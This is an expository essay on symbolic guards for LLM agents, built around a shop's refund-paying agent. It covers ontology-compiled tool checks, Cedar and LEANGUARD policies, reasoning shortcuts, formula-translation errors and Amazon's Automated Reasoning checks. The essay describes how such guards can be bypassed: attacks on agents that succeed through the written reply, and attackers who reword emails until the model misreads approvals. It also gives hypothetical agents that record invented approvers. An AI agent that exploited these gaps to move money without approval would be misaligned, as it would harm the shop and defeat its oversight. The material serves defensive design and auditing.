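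The generated code turns axioms about classes, permitted values and how many values are allowed into checks that run at each tool call. In one example, a paper gives a temperature as "120 C". The agent calls the tool with the unit "C", and the tool rejects it because the ontology permits only "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The error message lists both, and the agent corrects the call.

An OWL reasoner given an axiom that every temperature unit is one of these two would infer that "C" is another name for one of them, much as it merged acc3 and acc4. The compiled tool instead compares strings and reports an error. Compilation gives the programmer a closed-world check from an open-world axiom, without a separate SHACL shape.

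For the shop, a compiled `record_refund` tool could require the approver as an argument, so the agent couldn't record the first refund without naming somebody. No tool would write `waivedBy`, so the agent couldn't record the made-up relation either. As with the SHACL shape, the tool would still have to check the name against the approval log.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers about metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-shaped molecules, with 6,705 facts that people had annotated. Wrong facts and missed facts both lower the F1 score, which was 0.826 overall. When they switched off the code that checks the agent's entries and returns errors, F1 for the steps of each chemical synthesis fell from 0.843 to 0.572, mainly because the agent left more steps incomplete. Scores for the other three categories of fact hardly changed.

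The checks helped a great deal with long, structured records. The test doesn't show whether rejecting bad entries or explaining the errors helped more, because the researchers removed both together. Every chemical the agent recorded was correct, but it missed 42% of those in the papers. The checks couldn't catch these omissions because they only examined calls that the agent made.

For a payment system, the main worry is the compiler, because a language model writes the checking code and nothing proves that the code matches the axioms. By contrast, there is a proof that SHAcOWL's rewritten shapes give the same verdicts as the originals. Writing the tools and prompts cost only $5.70, so the shop could afford to generate them and have a programmer review each check. The researchers tested one ontology on one kind of document, and they haven't yet tried recompiling after a change to the ontology.

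### What an ontology adds to plain checks

The clearest advantage of an ontology is that one rule can cover many tools. Suppose the shop's agent can pay refunds, send bank transfers and issue gift cards. The ontology can place all three under a class MoneyOut, with one rule requiring a manager's approval for anything in that class. When the shop adds another such tool, it only has to assign the tool to the class. This is also how SecureGARD could apply rules learned on one benchmark to two others with different tools.

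Simpler languages can do this too. Cedar's *Policy examples* recommends collecting actions into groups, and a policy can then refer to the whole group:

```
permit (principal, action in Action::"moneyOut", resource)
when { context.managerApproved };
```

*LEANGUARD* uses a related method for a second benchmark that has 199 tools. A reviewed contract lists what each tool does, such as reading a record or placing a trade, and one general rule requires a specific grant for each of these effects.

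In all of these systems, somebody has to classify each new tool correctly. If the shop forgets to put gift cards in the group, the policy above doesn't permit them, so they stay blocked by default. A policy that *forbids* unapproved actions in the group wouldn't stop them if another policy allowed them. An ontology has the same problem with an unclassified action.

Ontologies also let a reasoner look for contradictions before anyone uses the rules, but Cedar's analysis tool can do similar checks without an ontology. In an example from AWS, one policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The tool detects that the second policy completely overrides the first. It can also show whether a revised policy permits more than the original.

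Neither kind of analysis can check whether a rule matches its author's intent. AWS's documentation sets a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the policy beneath it requires an amount less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The policy is consistent, so the shop would find the mistake only by testing that amount or reading the rule closely.

A description logic becomes more useful when the rules depend on a large body of knowledge that someone else maintains. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the enforceable medical requirements because they lacked the expertise to fill in details such as the right dosage units for different medicines. An existing medical ontology might supply some of these details, along with the classes that each medicine belongs to. A hospital could run the reasoner in advance, save the results in a table, and have the guard look up each prescription there. The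 guard would still treat a medicine missing from the table as unapproved.

That machinery isn't worth the trouble for a shop with four classes and a handful of tools. A few conditions in the payment code, which would read the approval from a log that the agent can't write to, would enforce the shop's refund rules and be much easier for staff to check.

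## Whether the symbols match the world

Reading approvals from a log stops unapproved refunds only if the log is right and the agent has no other way to send money. The designers of *LEANGUARD*, the guard written in the proof language Lean, proved that it allows a tool call only if the call satisfies the written policy. Like FORGE's guarantee, the proof assumes complete coverage and correct facts. It also assumes that the formal policy is correct. A guard that uses closed-world reasoning and has to answer in time needs two more assumptions. The full argument is then:

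1. Every action that the rules cover passes through the guard.
2. The symbols correctly describe the action and the situation.
3. Every relation that the guard treats as complete is complete.
4. The rules express what their authors meant.
5. The check finishes before the action runs, and its facts are still true at that point.

Therefore, no forbidden action occurs.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If any one is false, a forbidden action can get through even if the guard's logic is flawless.

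### Bypasses, gaps and delays

An agent's written reply is also an action, but a guard on tool calls doesn't examine it. *LEANGUARD* tests its guard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In the customer-service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm lay in the reply succeeded 41.0% of the time without a guard and 30.2% with one. The shop's guard could likewise hold a refund while the agent promises it to the customer in writing.

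Like the sanctions list, the shop's own payment log can be incomplete even when it is assumed to be complete. Suppose the connection to the bank drops just after the program sends a refund. If the program logs payments only once the bank confirms them, the log has no entry, so a closed-world check treats the refund as unpaid and the agent pays it again. LEANGUARD avoids this by recording a reservation before the tool runs and keeping it while the outcome is unknown.

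A slow check is safe if the program waits for the result before acting, though the wait may be long, as it was with some of the OWL reasoners. It becomes dangerous if the program times out and pays anyway, or if the facts change during the wait.

### One wrong fact in 200

The premise about the symbols is the hardest to secure. Suppose each refund depends on one safety-relevant fact that a language model reads from an email, such as whether a manager approved it. The model gets one such fact in 200 wrong, and the errors are independent. Over 1,000 refunds, the chance that at least one wrong fact reaches the guard is

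$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.993$$

or about 99.3%, and the expected number of wrong facts is five. To bring the chance below 1%, the model could make only about one error in 100,000.

Only some wrong facts lead to a forbidden payment. If the model misses a real approval, the shop only delays a legitimate refund. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 refunds have no approval, and the model wrongly reports an approval in 1 out of 200 such cases. The chance that at least one unapproved refund goes out is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. That is much lower than 99.3%, but still too high for a hard constraint.

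Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the emails come from ten web forms, 100 from each, and the model either reads a form correctly every time or misreads it every time. With the same average error rate, the chance of at least one wrong fact falls to 4.9%, but one misread form produces 100 of them. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, describe another link between errors, in which one misread result in a language model's long series of tool calls can spoil the steps that follow. The average rate is almost irrelevant against an attacker, who can keep rewording an email until the model misreads it.

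As with the invented approver in the SHACL check, the rules catch a wrong fact only if it conflicts with something else on record. Lazzari and colleagues define a model's reliability as consistency with background knowledge, so a network that always named the wrong artist as an influence could count as perfectly reliable.

### When the facts come from a database

When the guard reads approvals from the log, the model cannot get them wrong. In *LEANGUARD*, a program copies the relevant facts from the database before each decision. Text in emails or tool outputs does not count as evidence, and SecureGARD similarly does not accept the agent's own claims as facts.

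Databases contain errors too, but correcting a wrong entry fixes the problem, whereas a model that misreads emails can make a new error with each one. If a clerk enters the wrong account number for a customer, all of that customer's refunds go to the wrong account, but only until somebody corrects the entry. The shop can also compare its log with another record, for instance by sending managers a monthly list of the refunds they supposedly approved.

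The database can't ensure that the agent is asking about the right refund. If a customer writes about r7 and the agent calls `pay_refund(r4)`, the guard can let the wrong refund through even when every fact about r4 is correct.

Some facts also come from conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to an exchange instead of a refund. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to the exact action, its details and the state of the database, and accepts it only once. In the experiments, though, a language model simulated the confirmation screen, and an audit found that it had generated some confirmations incorrectly. A real button would avoid this error, but a customer could still press it without reading the screen.

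### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A network can give correct final answers that obey the rules while attaching the wrong meaning to a symbol on every input. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a *reasoning shortcut* in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

The main example is a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The training images are labelled with whether the car should stop, but not with which pedestrians or lights they contain. Since either one means "stop", a network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light and every red light for a pedestrian still makes the right decision. The mistake matters when somebody reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

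| In the street | What the network reports | Car's decision | Ambulance's decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop, but should go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | **Go, but should stop** |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

More data of the same kind doesn't help, even if it includes every combination, because the correct network and the confused one give the same answers on all of it. Testing the car's decisions can't reveal the problem either.

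The shop would run this risk if it trained a classifier using the rule "hold if unapproved or suspicious" and the only labels were whether staff paid or held past refunds. If the classifier had swapped the two concepts and the shop later exempted small refunds from approval, the shop would start paying suspicious small refunds.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) describe shortcuts in terms of logical models. The confused network's interpretation makes every rule true, so it is a model of the rules, though not the intended one. They also count trivial satisfaction, such as passing every check by predicting nothing, as a shortcut.

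*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* counts the unintended interpretations that the rules allow. In a small case, four network outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The rules require the first and last digits to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Even if every output must also have a different digit, eight assignments satisfy the rules, and seven of them are wrong. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two assignments, and also fixing the first as 0 leaves only the intended one.

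The same paper found shortcuts in all eight benchmark tasks it examined. Requiring a different concept for each output removed them in only two. In one driving task, the repair procedure had to fix all 21 concepts individually, which left none to be learned from the rules. These results may overstate the problem for the four tasks that don't involve digits, because the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples for each. A full training set might rule out more of the wrong interpretations.

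The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the final decisions, but this can take a lot of work. The shop could do it fairly easily by using its approval log to label past emails. Marconato and colleagues also point out that shortcuts do no harm if only the final decisions matter and the rules never change.

### From sentences to formulas

A language model can translate a written policy into logical rules before anyone uses the guard, and translate each email or answer into logical facts while the guard is running. A mistake in a rule can affect every later decision.

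Suppose the policy is that refunds above 500 euros need a supervisor's signature, and a model translating it into a formula writes "below 500". The formula has no syntax errors, and a *solver*, a program that determines whether formulas can be true together, finds both it and the correct formula satisfiable, so the verdict alone can't reveal the mistake. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 translations by language models. Of these, 260 ran normally and gave the expected verdict but weren't equivalent to the reference formula.

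If somebody has already written the correct formula, the solver can check the translation against it by looking for a case in which one is true and the other false. For the refund limit that AWS's policy misstated, the solver would find the case of exactly $500. But a shop that already had the correct formula wouldn't need a translation.

Singh and colleagues therefore used such comparisons to train a language model that judges translations without a reference translation. It scores a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 96% of the time. Nearly a third of the test items used problem texts that also appeared in training, but excluding them barely changed the result. The model is accurate enough to choose which rules a person should review first, but not to replace that review.

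In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose translating the formula back into ordinary language, translating that into logic again, and checking that the two formulas agree. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, a round-trip check ranked the correct translation higher only 58% of the time, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that a wrong formula can pass the check. For example, a formula that wrongly encodes "below 500" translates into the English phrase "below 500" and then back into the same wrong formula, so the two formulas agree.

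Sometimes a sentence has no single correct translation into logic. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates requirements into temporal logic. The researchers removed 48% of the benchmark data before testing, after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system then reached 96% and 100% accuracy on the two strictest sets, but on real driving law it was limited mainly by a formal vocabulary that lacked terms needed to express the law.

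*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of symbolic checks, argues that a language model may do the translating as long as a sound checker decides what to accept. It cites a system that solved 95% of a set of mathematics problems, with Lean checking every accepted step. This works well for mathematics because the problems already have formal statements and only the proofs are in doubt. In the shop, Lean could check that a payment follows from "a manager approved r1", but not that the email meant a manager had approved r1.

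### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that translates both policies and answers. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

1. Language models turn a policy document into rules and a list of variables, which people can review and correct.
2. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a claim.
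3. A solver compares the translations. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver checks the claim against the premises and the rules.

The service does separate "entailed" from "merely satisfiable". Here M stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for the claim.

| Finding | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The premises contradict the rules |
| Invalid | M, P ⊨ ¬C | The claim must be false |
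| Valid | M, P ⊨ C | The claim must be true |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | The claim may be true or false |

"Satisfiable" corresponds to "undecided" in a three-valued guard, and the service tests for contradictions first, as such a guard should. In one example, a park charges less in the low season, gives seniors a discount and sells credits that cover part of the fee. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough, and the chatbot answers no. The solver returns "satisfiable" because the senior would need $35.75 without credits but only about $35.34 with them.

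Even a "valid" result means only that the claim follows from the premises, which the service takes from the text it is checking. If the agent writes "A manager approved r1, so we can pay it", the service may find this valid although nobody approved r1. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives a similar example, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which may count as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The service reports any parts of the text that it couldn't translate, and the shop's program should hold the refund if there are any.

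According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns findings but doesn't block anything, so the program also has to do the blocking itself. AWS suggests that an application may show a "satisfiable" answer with a caveat, which might be fine for a question about park fees but would be a mistake for a payment.

An and colleagues tested the service three times on each of 563 questions and answers about policy documents. Nobody had corrected the automatically generated rules.

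| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language models judge directly, all must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |

The researchers report "99.4% soundness" for the first method because only 10 of all 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A guard that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. They acknowledge this and also report recall, which was only 14.9%. The shop would care more about the last column, which shows that about one approval in 18 was wrong.

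Requiring agreement cut the wrong approvals from 27 to 10. If the three translations had failed independently, almost none would have remained, so the models must often make the same mistake or depend on the same faulty rule. The language models that judged the answers directly made three times as many wrong approvals, but they also approved more than twice as many valid answers. On these figures, the logic makes approvals only slightly more trustworthy. Its clearer advantage is showing which rules led to each verdict.

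Correcting the rules by hand seems to help. For an airline's refund policy, it reduced wrong approvals from 2 of 13 approvals to 0 of 20 and raised recall from 25% to 45.5%. But the test had only 18 answers that the service should have rejected. A service that wrongly approves 15% of such answers would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 18. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while correcting the rules.

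The corrections took several hours, partly because the policy was unclear. It offered a refund for delays of at least five hours but didn't specify whether passengers who flew anyway could claim one. If its writers never decided, a translation can't express what they meant. Other requirements, such as staying neutral, may be clear to people but impossible for a symbolic check to enforce. "You don't have the rules of the entire world," Amazon's Neha Rungta said in AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024).

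The three translations also take 5 to 15 seconds on average. That is acceptable for most refunds, but often too slow for an instant bank transfer.

### Auditing each premise

Supporters of guards can reply that every safety measure rests on assumptions, and that a guard's assumptions are at least explicit. An auditor can then test each one separately, which is much harder when a language model alone decides whether to pay.

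The experiments with *LEANGUARD* support this reply. The researchers replayed the guard's records and reproduced all 7,720 of its decisions. They could also look for the cause when a language model flagged 88 guarded conversations for breaking the original policy. In some, the language model had overlooked evidence that the guard used. Others involved requirements missing from the formal policy, or the incorrect confirmations described earlier. Each of these problems has a different remedy.

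The symbols are easier to audit if each one corresponds to a simple question. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks contracts against a company's policy. The system links every basic fact in its rules to one true-or-false question about the text. A lawyer could answer the same questions for a sample of contracts and count the system's mistakes. To test the rules, the researchers alter documents to violate the policy and check whether each violation triggers the right rule.

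Some premises are easier to confirm than others. The shop can remove the agent's other routes to the bank, make its program hold every payment until the check finishes, and review a handful of rules line by line. But it can only estimate from a sample how often a model misreads facts in emails. If an auditor checks 600 facts and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below one in 200. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 facts without an error. Even then, the result would apply only to emails like those in the sample, and an attacker's emails may be quite different.

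The shop can still use an audit to estimate how much risk remains. If each of the five premises has at most a 1% chance of failing during a year, the chance that any of them fails that year is at most 5%, whether or not the failures are related. A guarantee can therefore be useful even though its assumptions may be false. If the audit finds too many misread approvals, the shop can switch to the approval log. For a fact that exists only in an email, it can ask a person or accept the model's error rate.
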